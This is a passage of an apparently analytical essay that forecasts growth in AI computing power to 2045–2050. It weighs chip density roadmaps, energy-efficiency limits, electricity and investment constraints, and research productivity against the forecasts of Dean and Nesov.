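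After A3, silicon itself makes it hard to shrink transistors further. Imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that very short transistors need very thin channels, or current leaks through them when they are off. But in a silicon channel only a few nanometres thick, electrons move much less easily, and the transistor carries too little current. Imec proposes to replace silicon with semiconductors made of single layers of atoms. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* puts A2, the first generation to use them, at about 2041, and Wccftech gives 2043. So the last part of the 20-year forecast depends on a material that no one has used in a mass-produced processor.

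TSMC's public plans cover fewer years. The company promises that its A14 process, due in 2028, will fit at least 20% more logic than its 2 nm process into the same area. It also says circuits will run up to 15% faster at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. Combining the 20% density gain with the maximum speed gain gives 1.38x in about three years, or 1.11x a year.

### Memory on the chip and chips on top of each other

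Processors keep the data they are using in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. In the main version of TSMC's 3 nm process, a cell occupies 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in the company's 5 nm process, although logic became about 1.6 times as dense.

If SRAM doesn't shrink, it limits chip density more as logic shrinks. Suppose SRAM covers a fifth of a chip and stays the same size while everything else follows imec's roadmap. The chip would then be only 2.2 times as dense by 2038, instead of 3.2 times, and the yearly gain would fall from 1.10x to 1.07x. This may be too pessimistic, because imec's design studies suggest that stacked transistors can make SRAM smaller too.

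Chipmakers can also put the SRAM on a separate chip, made with an older process, and attach it above or below the logic. Imec's broader plan, CMOS 2.0, would split a processor into layers and make each with the most suitable process. Moving the SRAM frees leading-edge silicon for arithmetic, but this is a one-time gain.

Putting one logic chip on top of another doesn't contribute to Dean's 1.2x. It doubles the computing in a package but also uses twice as much silicon, so compute per area of silicon stays the same. CFETs do contribute, because they stack two transistors in the same area of a single wafer.

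The next table combines the density trends with different assumptions about design and extends imec's rate beyond 2038. The last column also includes Dean's 1.3x for chip production.

| Density | Design | Compute per area | After 20 years | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10x, imec's roadmap | 1.1x, past rate | 1.21x | 48x | 1.58x |
| 1.10x | 1.05x | 1.16x | 19x | 1.51x |
| 1.07x, SRAM stops shrinking | 1.05x | 1.12x | 10x | 1.46x |
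| 1.10x | none | 1.10x | 7x | 1.43x |

So 1.2x a year requires the roadmap to stay on schedule and design to improve nearly as fast as before. If design improves at half its past rate, compute per area reaches only half the required 38x after 20 years. The effect on yearly growth in total compute is smaller. Even with no design gains, total compute would grow 1.43x a year if chip production grew 1.3x a year.

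### Power and heat

These estimates assume that chips can run all the added transistors at full speed. If compute per area grows faster than energy efficiency, each square millimetre gives off more heat.

The roadmaps project only modest energy savings. TSMC's best case is a 30% reduction in power over three years, an efficiency gain of 1.13x a year. Wires probably use most of the energy in a modern chip, and Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much that energy could fall. Charging a wire takes energy proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage. IRDS expects voltage to fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, which would cut the energy by a factor of 1.36. If wires also shorten in line with the gate pitch, the total saving is 1.7x in 15 years, or less than 1.04x a year. With imec's smaller cells, wires would shorten in both directions and the saving would be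 about 2.5x by 2038, or 1.08x a year.

If compute per area grew 1.2x a year and energy efficiency 1.1x, a chip would give off 5.7 times as much heat per square millimetre after 20 years. Starting from the H100's level, that would be about 4.9 watts per square millimetre. Laboratories have removed more than 10 watts per square millimetre by running liquid through tiny channels in the silicon, so cooling such a chip isn't impossible. But heat is uneven across a chip, and stacking makes it harder to remove because heat from one layer has to pass through another. In a talk reported by imec, Luc Van den hove, who led imec for many years, named getting power in and heat out as one of the main obstacles to progress.

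Imec plans to deliver power through the back of the wafer, move voltage regulators into the chip package and improve cooling. Designers can also lower the voltage, but this slows the chip down. Dally describes a small 5 nm Nvidia test chip that did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts on data that was half zeros. A B200 does about 9 trillion per joule, based on the 9,000 trillion operations a second given in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

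At its lowest speed, the test chip would have done only about a third as much computing per square millimetre as a B200. At its highest speed, it would have done about four times as much, but with much worse energy efficiency. The comparison favours the test chip, which didn't have to support a large memory or network connections. Still, it shows that companies can get part of the remaining gain in energy efficiency only by using more silicon, which Dean's forecast assumes is scarce.

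### Landauer's bound

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum but doesn't save energy overall, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saved.

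Today's chips are far from this limit. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, about 500,000 times Landauer's bound of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. That figure for the bound assumes that a bare 16-bit multiplier has 4,800 transistors, that a tenth of them switch in each operation, and that each switch erases one bit.

Conventional chips can't come close to that bound. A transistor that stored a bit with the minimum energy would constantly make errors, and the wires between transistors also use energy.

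### The limit for conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit for CMOS, the technology behind almost all digital chips. They added up the energy that an ideal 4-bit operation would use in transistors and in wires:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They gave each quantity a range.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
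|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's bound plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier, up to one with heavy overhead |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | Up to 10 times better than today |
| Length per wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the gate pitch |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | One for each switch |
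| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Lowest practical voltage, up to the IRDS forecast |

In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy. Ho and colleagues left out leakage current. They calculated that with older transistors, leakage alone would use 520 watts in a chip the size of the H100. The FinFET, a transistor shape introduced in the 2010s, cut that to about a hundredth of a watt.

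They then drew values at random from the ranges many times, allowing for possible correlations between the quantities. This gave an estimated limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy rises with the square of a number's length in bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the best possible chip is 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, or 41 to about 1,040 times.

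| Total gain possible over the H100 | Years at 1.2x | Years at 1.31x | Years at 1.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41x | 20 | 14 | 11 |
| 207x | 29 | 20 | 16 |
| 1,040x | 38 | 26 | 21 |

The middle column uses the rate of Koomey's law since 2000. The years count from the H100's launch in 2022. If chips improve 1.31x a year until 2028, they would gain a factor of five, leaving 41x of the central estimate. Growth of 1.2x a year could then continue for another 20 years, just past the end of Dean and Nesov's forecast period in 2045. At the low end of the range, growth would stop around 2040.

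How much improvement remains depends on the number format. The central estimate leaves room for about a 120x improvement over the B200 on 16-bit numbers and about 520x on 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure is larger because Ho and colleagues assumed that switching from 16 bits to 4 could cut energy per operation 16-fold, while the B200 speeds up only fourfold. At 1.2x a year, reaching the limit would take 26 years on 16-bit numbers and 34 years on 4-bit numbers.

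The estimate is optimistic in other ways. Its lower figure for wire length covers only wires inside the arithmetic circuits, but chips also have to fetch data. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules for reading one bit from ordinary memory. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the 0.15 picojoules they give for a 16-bit operation. Chips reuse each number many times to reduce the energy spent on reading, but they can't eliminate it.

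This limit applies to energy efficiency, not directly to compute per area. A company with enough electricity and cooling could keep buying denser chips after efficiency stopped improving, but its power use would then grow as fast as its compute.

### Reversible and optical computing

Ho and colleagues left out several technologies that could get around the limit. One is reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, so Landauer's bound doesn't apply to it. An ordinary chip charges a wire and then loses the energy as heat, while a reversible, or adiabatic, circuit charges the wire gradually and recovers most of the energy.

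The circuit loses less energy when it charges more slowly. Making each step ten times as long cuts the loss roughly tenfold, but the circuit then does a tenth as much work in the same time, so matching the original speed takes ten times the silicon. In 2026 chips are expensive and electricity is plentiful, so this is a bad trade. Designers would also have to redesign processors from scratch to make signals arrive at the right moments. Companies have made test circuits that recover some of their energy, but no reversible processor competes with an AI chip.

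Light is closer to commercial use for moving data than for calculating. Sending a bit electrically from one chip to another takes 1 to 10 picojoules, and optical links can carry data much further without a large increase in energy. Imec's plans for future systems include optical connections inside chip packages. These could save a good deal of energy in large AI systems without changing any chip's FLOP/s.

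Optical processors multiply numbers by passing light through optical components, but they still need electronics to store the data and convert it into light and back. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described one that ran standard AI models and did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity. That is 0.84 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100, which was then three years old. Optical components are also far larger than transistors, so they seem unlikely to raise compute per unit of chip area.

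New kinds of computing hardware could still matter over 20 years, especially as gains from smaller transistors become more expensive. But none is far enough along to support an estimate of the growth rate for the 2030s.

### What FLOP/s leaves out

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. The agent figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so each unit of rated speed could run 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

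Memory matters so much because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. With 8-bit numbers, the chip does only about two operations per byte it reads. An H100 could do about 590 in the time it takes to read that byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that a chip uses each parameter it reads for many answers. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, and AI agents build up long histories. The number of users a chip can serve therefore depends on how much memory it has and how fast it can read it.

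A chip's FLOP/s rating may not reflect improvements in memory or in the links between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads data 1.4 times as fast. Blackwell made further gains possible by linking 72 chips closely enough to share a large model, while a standard H100 server links eight.

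Over longer periods, FLOP/s has overstated progress on tasks limited by how fast a chip can read memory. The K20X could read 250 gigabytes a second and the B200 can read 8,000, a 32x gain over 12 years, while rated speed rose 5,000x. Number formats also became smaller, so a gigabyte now holds eight times as many numbers, but that still means a chip can read only about 256x as many numbers per second.

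Part of the gain in 2026 may come from correcting this imbalance. If so, agent capacity could continue to outgrow FLOP/s for a few years as chipmakers add memory and faster links. But once memory and communication no longer limit the chips, agent capacity can grow no faster than FLOP/s.

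## The electricity and money each growth rate requires

Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in energy efficiency gives the growth in power that AI data centres need. If compute grows 1.56x a year and efficiency improves 1.2x, power has to grow 1.3x a year, but only 1.11x if efficiency improves 1.4x. Growth in spending is calculated the same way, using price-performance instead of energy efficiency.

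### Power in 2045 and 2050

The table projects the power capacity of AI data centres from two starting points in 2031. The first is 370 gigawatts (GW), which Europe 2031 forecasts after allowing for a shortage of EUV machines. The second is a much more cautious 100 GW. The middle row uses the rate of Koomey's law since 2000. A terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW.

| Growth in energy efficiency | Growth in power | 370 GW becomes, by 2045 | By 2050 | 100 GW becomes, by 2045 | By 2050 |
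|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.30x | 14.6 TW | 54 TW | 3.9 TW | 14.6 TW |
| 1.31x | 1.19x | 4.3 TW | 10.2 TW | 1.2 TW | 2.8 TW |
| 1.4x | 1.11x | 1.7 TW | 2.9 TW | 0.5 TW | 0.8 TW |

The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), which reports on the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly outlook. That is an average of 3.7 terawatts (TW). The 54 TW in the top row is almost 15 times as much, and more than twice the rate at which people now use all forms of energy combined.

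The IEA's figures for 2030 imply that data centres will use about half of their capacity on average, though AI data centres probably use more because their chips are so expensive to leave idle. At half capacity, the 54 TW falls to 27 TW, still seven times today's generation, and the 2.9 TW falls to about 1.4 TW, or two-fifths of today's generation.

Only the bottom row keeps power demand comfortable if the starting point is 370 GW, but with efficiency growing 1.4x a year, conventional chips would probably reach Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit around 2039. The top row assumes that efficiency grows as fast as Dean's 1.2x a year for compute per area, so that chips don't run hotter.

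We can also work backwards from a power budget to a growth rate. Suppose AI data centres have 3.7 TW of capacity in 2045, equal to the world's average generation today, and efficiency improves 1.2x a year. Compute could then grow 1.41x a year from 370 GW, or 1.55x a year from 100 GW. Both paths end with the same amount of compute, so the second grows faster only because it starts with less. If efficiency improved 1.31x a year, compute could grow 1.54x a year from 370 GW.

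That budget is generous. The IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. That would bring average generation for all uses to about 7 TW.

### How fast countries have added electricity

China's electricity generation rose from about 1,350 TWh in 2000 to about 10,000 TWh in 2024, or 1.09x a year. South Korea's grew about 1.12x a year for three decades from 1970, starting from a very small base. No large country has sustained growth close to 1.3x a year.

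Power growth of 1.11x a year would match the fastest national expansions. Going from 370 GW to 2.9 TW adds 2.5 TW of capacity. Running at half capacity, the extra data centres would use about 1.3 TW on average. China's average electricity use rose by about 1 TW from 2000 to 2024. The AI industry would need to add somewhat more than that in less time, but it could build worldwide.

At 1.3x a year, the industry would have to add 12.5 TW of capacity in 2050 alone, more than three times the current average output of the world's power stations. Growth would have to slow long before then unless efficiency improved faster than Dean's 1.2x.

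### The IEA's outlook

In a 2026 special report, the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh in its November outlook, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

The IEA expects the electricity used by AI-focused data centres to triple over the five years, which is 1.25x a year. If energy efficiency keeps improving at the 1.34x a year that Pilz and colleagues found, compute would grow about 1.67x a year. If efficiency improves by 1.2x a year, compute would grow 1.5x. The IEA's central projection therefore implies compute growth close to Dean's 1.56x a year, in years when he expected much faster growth. Electricity use has grown faster recently, and AI-focused data centres used 50% more in 2025 than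 in 2024.

TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that data centres of all kinds now total about 120 GW and that the IEA expects another 120 GW before 2030, three-quarters of it for AI. Adding that 90 GW to the 30 GW AI had at the start of 2026 would bring AI's capacity to about 120 GW. The lower starting point in the table is close to this figure, and 370 GW is about three times as high. A 2025 forecast by Dean's group, which Europe 2031 scaled down, was higher still, at 435 GW by 2030.

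The IEA's projection is low because the agency expects shortages of chips, memory, packaging and power equipment to last for several years. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would also need far more electricity than the grids there can now supply. A solar or wind project takes one to five years, but new transmission lines can take three to five times as long.

Some developers are building their own gas-fired power stations instead. This may not be faster, because orders for gas turbines jumped 70% in 2025 and manufacturers can't keep up. A data centre that relies on its own gas power also needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such gas power by 2030.

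Most of these obstacles are delays, and 20 years is long enough to build transmission lines and turbine factories. The IEA sees a possible upside after 2030, once investment has relieved the shortages. The obstacles are therefore good reasons to lower the starting point in 2031, but weaker reasons to lower the growth rate after that.

The agency also found that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. That figure can't go into the table because it includes gains from better software and smaller models. Companies have moved to tasks such as video generation and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

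### Data centres in orbit

Putting data centres in space would avoid the wait for a grid connection. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a network of satellites carrying the company's AI chips. A solar panel in a suitable orbit is almost always in sunlight, and the researchers estimated that it could generate up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground. They thought launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would make the cost of launching a power supply comparable to the cost of energy for data centres on Earth. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

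When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it described a much larger plan to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year. With 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, they would add 100 GW a year. If each rocket carries 100 tonnes, that takes 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

Launch might be affordable. Using SpaceX's figure for weight and Google's for launch price, putting a gigawatt into orbit would cost $2bn, compared with the $50bn that Dylan Patel estimated for a gigawatt of AI data centre. Cooling is difficult because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at 60°C radiates about 1.2 kilowatts per square metre from its two sides, so each gigawatt needs about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator panels, plus more to offset the heat they absorb from the sun.

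Even if all this works, it removes only one limit on growth, because the chips still have to come from the same factories and someone still has to pay for them. SpaceX's 100 GW a year would be a large addition in the 2030s, but it is less than 1% of the 12.5 TW that power growth of 1.3x a year would require in 2050.

### Spending as a share of the world economy

After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725bn on capital investment in 2026. The total had barely changed by October, when their guidance added up to $720–740bn (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5bn, while Microsoft had cut its plan by $5bn because suppliers delivered capacity late.

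This is nearly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*), so spending has grown about 1.7x a year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies goes up to $1,163bn (LaC News24, 2026, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*).

The next table starts from $730bn in 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output that year at $126.3 trillion. The table assumes output grows 2.5% a year after inflation, close to the IMF's projections. If AI made output grow faster, the shares of world output would be lower.

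| Yearly growth in spending | Spending in 2045 | Share of world output | Spending in 2050 | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | $4.5 trillion | 2% | $7.2 trillion | 3% |
| 1.15x | $10 trillion | 5% | $21 trillion | 9% |
| 1.2x | $23 trillion | 12% | $58 trillion | 25% |
| 1.3x | $107 trillion | 53% | $396 trillion | 173% |

At 1.3x a year, spending would pass today's world output in about 20 years. Even 1.2x a year would require about a quarter of world output by 2050, which is roughly what the world now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories.

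The starting figure includes Amazon's warehouses, and about a third of Amazon's third-quarter investment was outside its cloud division. But the figure leaves out Oracle, the Chinese companies and many smaller builders. These errors make little difference over two decades. If the true figure for 2026 were twice as high, spending that grew 1.3x a year would reach world output less than three years sooner.

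Railways and telecoms give some idea of how much an economy can invest in one technology. British railway investment peaked at about 7% of national output in 1847, and American telecoms investment at a little over 1% in 2000. The four companies' spending equals a little over 2% of American output (0.6% of the world's), which is already above the telecoms peak but below the railway peak.

The railway peak was also brief and involved one rich country. Reaching 5% of output across the whole world would be harder, and staying there harder still. If AI spending reached that share by 2045, it would grow about 1.15x a year from 2026. Compute would then grow 1.56x a year only if price-performance improved about 1.36x a year, a little below Nesov's 1.4x. Achieving both would be hard but is conceivable.

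The IEA expects much less. It puts investment in AI infrastructure at $32 trillion by 2050, according to TechRadar, and Asianet Newsable reports an additional $4 trillion of data centre investment by 2030. If the two totals cover the same kinds of spending, $28 trillion is left for 2031 to 2050. For spending to add up to that, it would need to grow only about 3% a year from about $1 trillion in 2030. Combined with Nesov's figure of 1.4x a year for price-performance, compute would grow about 1.44x a year.

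The IEA's figures also help in choosing a starting point for power. Spending $4 trillion to add 120 GW comes to about $33bn per gigawatt. At that price, going from 30 GW to 370 GW by 2031 would cost about $11 trillion. If the four companies' spending grew 1.3x a year, it would total $9.3 trillion from 2026 to 2031, and other buyers would have to supply the rest. At 1.1x a year, it would total $5.6 trillion, enough for about 170 GW of new capacity. Reaching 370 GW therefore requires the boom to continue into the 2030s, and the slow phase of growth would begin with spending already several times higher than today's.

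### Where the money comes from

Until 2026 the technology companies could increase their investment by spending a larger share of the cash their businesses generated. In *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, Murugaboopathy (2026) reports that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to $556.9bn, while their cash from operations rose 29%, to $542.9bn. Capital spending had been about two-thirds of that cash, and it slightly exceeded it for the first time in data that begin in 2011.

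This was a one-off gain, like AI's rising share of chip factories. From now on, spending can grow only as fast as the companies' cash, unless they borrow or sell shares. They have already cut share buybacks by 83%, so further cuts would free little cash. In the third quarter Amazon raised $48.1bn of long-term debt, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $29bn of debt and about $12bn from selling shares.

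Borrowing can keep the boom going for some years, but the loans have to be repaid, so in the long run AI customers have to pay for the equipment. Google expects its servers to last six years. If all $7.2 trillion of spending in the 1.1x case went on equipment with six-year lives, the industry would need about $5.7 trillion a year from customers by 2050, or about 2.5% of world output, to cover depreciation, before paying for electricity or staff.

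Amazon thinks its cloud division could become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years, which is in line with growth on this scale. Nesov's figure of $100bn a year for a mildly useful product would support far less, so even 1.1x growth from today's spending requires AI to be a commercial success.

### The conflict over the cost of silicon

The agreement on about 1.55x pairs Dean's 1.3x for chip production with Nesov's 1.1x for investment. Both can be true of the same industry only if the cost of each square millimetre of chip falls quickly. Buying 1.3x as much silicon every year with 1.1x as much money means that its cost, including its share of the server and the building, falls 15% a year:

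1 − 1.1/1.3 = 0.154

Over the 17 years from 2028 to 2045, the cost per area of silicon would have to fall 17-fold. But in the same discussion, Nesov said it probably wouldn't fall at all, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make. If he is right, his 1.1x annual growth in investment buys only 1.1x as much silicon each year. Combined with Dean's 1.2x annual growth in compute per area, that means compute grows 1.32x a year.

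Lower profit margins could close part of the gap. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that data centres with Nvidia chips would cost 30 to 60% less if most of Nvidia's margin disappeared. The table spreads such savings over the 17 years and keeps investment growing 1.1x a year.

| Change in cost per area | Growth in chip production | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10x | 1.32x |
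| One-off fall of 30% | 1.12x | 1.35x |
| One-off fall of 60% | 1.16x | 1.39x |
| Falls 9% a year, Dean's 1.1x more area per dollar | 1.21x | 1.45x |
| Falls 15% a year | 1.30x | 1.56x |

Savings from margins alone can't preserve the agreement. Neither can Dean's own assumption that a dollar buys 1.1x as much area every year, even though it already includes a very large saving from margins.

Nesov's estimate of 1.4x a year for price-performance could hold without any fall in cost per area if compute per area grew 1.4x a year, but imec's roadmap and past gains in chip design would provide far less than that. He also suggested that advanced packaging might make the rest of the data centre cheaper per transistor. This could help for a while, because networking, cooling and buildings are a large part of the total cost, but it seems unlikely to produce a 17-fold fall in cost.

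Dean's and Nesov's figures may be compatible, because Dean's describes the whole world's chip output and Nesov's describes one leading company's investment. World spending could grow 1.3x a year while the leader's grew 1.1x, even if costs didn't fall. But the leader's share of the world's compute would shrink 17-fold by 2045. A company like OpenAI, with 10 to 15% of the total in 2025, would end up with less than 1%, and its compute would grow 1.32x a year instead of 1.56x. World spending would also reach the limit in the previous table.

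So Dean's and Nesov's calculations support each other less than they seem to. If cost per area stays flat, compute growth of 1.56x a year requires spending to grow faster than the world economy can sustain for 20 years. If spending grows 1.1x a year, compute growth of 1.3x to 1.45x a year is easier to defend.

### Longer waits for bigger projects

Larger compute projects also take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in an AI company's compute adds about a year between planning an investment and seeing what it earns.

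| Investment in compute | What the company has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1bn | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3bn | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30bn | A very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| $30bn | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300bn | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

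Lead times matter because investors don't know how much AI will earn. Funding a thousandfold increase all at once would be ruinous if it turned out to be a mistake. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before paying for the next. Longer lead times delay each check, so growth slows even if every step succeeds.

OpenAI had over $15bn worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer waits, Epoch AI expects this around 2035. Reaching a trillion dollars by then still requires the value of the compute to grow about 1.5x a year, and its FLOP/s to grow faster, because each dollar buys more over time. So the longer waits are a reason to expect a slowdown before 2035, but not to expect growth to fall to Dean's rate by then.

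Lead times would matter less in the slow phase that Dean and Nesov had in mind. At 1.3x a year, spending takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, which leaves plenty of time to see returns. Suppose the first tenfold increase takes a year longer than planned and the next takes two years longer. The combined hundredfold increase then takes 20 years instead of 17, and average growth falls from 1.3x to 1.25x a year. At 1.1x a year, a tenfold increase takes 24 years, so an extra year hardly changes the rate.

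The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes lead times will grow, but thinks they could grow only about half that much. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors might learn to judge an AI system's value from tests, without waiting for sales.

### A boom followed by a slump

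AI spending is unlikely to follow a smooth curve. British railway investment fell by more than half within three years of its 1847 peak, and American telecoms investment fell by about half between 2000 and 2003. Nesov expected a similar fall in AI investment in the early 2030s.

Some investors expect cuts sooner. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, 52% of fund managers thought that at least one of the largest cloud companies would announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more. But when PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget.

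The IMF also modelled a slump in October 2026, in which disappointing results from AI lead companies to cut investment sharply and American shares fall 20%. World growth could then be 1.1% lower than in its main forecast by 2028, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). This would hurt AI companies because their customers would have less to spend and lenders would be more cautious.

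A slump makes a high average growth rate much harder to reach. If spending halved in the three years after 2028, it would then have to grow 1.18x a year for 14 years to average 1.1x a year from 2028 to 2045. Averaging 1.2x would require 1.31x a year, and averaging 1.3x would require 1.44x. Only the slowest of these recoveries looks plausible after investors have lost so much money.

Total compute would hold up better than spending, because chips already bought would keep working and creditors would sell bankrupt firms' data centres to new owners, probably at a discount. Buildings and grid connections last much longer than servers, so the next round of investment could go mostly to chips.

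Chip factories would recover more slowly. Chipmakers and ASML would cancel expansion plans as soon as orders fell, as they have in earlier slumps, and would wait for firm demand before resuming them. Each factory takes two to three years to build, so a three-year slump in spending could hold back production for five or six years.

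## Research effort, and whether AI could speed up chip progress

Both versions of the 1.56x estimate assume that chips will keep improving even as growth in spending slows. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, questioned this in the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*. He thought steady gains in hardware efficiency required exponentially rising research budgets and working hours. If spending on chips levelled off, he expected Nvidia and other chip companies to stop raising their research budgets and the gains to "drop to near zero".

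Nesov replied that he could use the price-performance trend as a starting point without being very confident in it. He agreed that if the trend ended, the slowdown from 2030 to 2050 would be even sharper than he had described. He also doubted that spending would level off completely, because wider adoption of AI could support growth for many years.

Todd made the same point about Dean's figures. He argued that transistor density had grown about 1.25x a year because investment in research kept rising, and that AI chips would have to fund most of that investment from now on. He acknowledged that phones and other products might bring in enough money to keep research growing.

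### The research behind Moore's law

The size of this effect depends on how much chip progress slows when research grows more slowly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research Moore's law has needed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of highly educated workers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

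"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the output of chip research by the doubling of transistors per chip every two years. That is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, or roughly 1.42x annually.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that research effort on chips rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. It assumes that the number of transistors per chip grew at a constant rate over that period. Research productivity is that yearly growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so it fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level. This is a fall of 6.8% a year, or a halving every ten years.

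The result depends on which research counts. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. Some of the alternative estimates use patents to adjust for this.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18x | 6.8% |
| Narrow, weighted by each firm's chip patents | 8x | 4.8% |
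| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26x | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347x | 13.6% |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of one company, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The other estimates are close enough to support the main finding that chip companies kept Moore's law going by raising research effort by roughly 5 to 8% a year for four decades.

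### If research grows more slowly

Bloom and colleagues describe the relationship with a simple equation:

growth rate of chip density = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the density already reached, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For growth to stay steady, rising research effort has to cancel out the increasing difficulty exactly, which gives

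growth rate of density = growth rate of research effort / β

Research effort grew about 7% a year and density grew 35%, so β, the ratio of the two, is 7/35, or 0.2. If research effort grew only 2% a year, density growth would settle at 2% / 0.2 = 10% a year, or about 1.11x. It would settle at 15% using the narrow measure of research and 9% using the broad one.

But density growth takes decades to settle at the new rate. A company that stops expanding its research department still employs its existing researchers, and they keep making progress. According to the equation, density growth would fall from 35% a year to 19% after 20 years of 2% research growth. If research effort stopped growing, density growth would still be 15% after 20 years. The equation therefore leads to Todd's "near zero" only in the very long run, not within the period that Dean and Nesov discussed.

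We can apply the same equation to Dean's forecast. Density on leading chips has grown only about 1.27x a year since 2006. If that required research effort to grow 7% a year, β is about 0.29, so progress gets harder more quickly than the main estimate implies. The next table assumes that compute per area follows this equation and starts at 1.25x a year in 2028. The last column also includes Dean's 1.3x for chip production.

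| Yearly growth in research effort | Compute per area, average for 2028–2045 | Rate in 2045 | Long-run rate | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, the past rate | 1.26x | 1.27x | 1.27x | 1.64x |
| 3% | 1.20x | 1.16x | 1.11x | 1.56x |
| 2% | 1.19x | 1.15x | 1.07x | 1.54x |
| none | 1.16x | 1.11x | 1.00x | 1.51x |

Dean's figure of 1.2x a year for compute per area corresponds to research growth of about 3% a year, less than half the past rate. Even if research didn't grow at all, total compute would grow about 1.5x a year until 2045 if chip production grew 1.3x a year. Slower research growth has a larger effect after 2045, which matters for forecasts that run to 2050 or beyond.

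### Who would pay for the research

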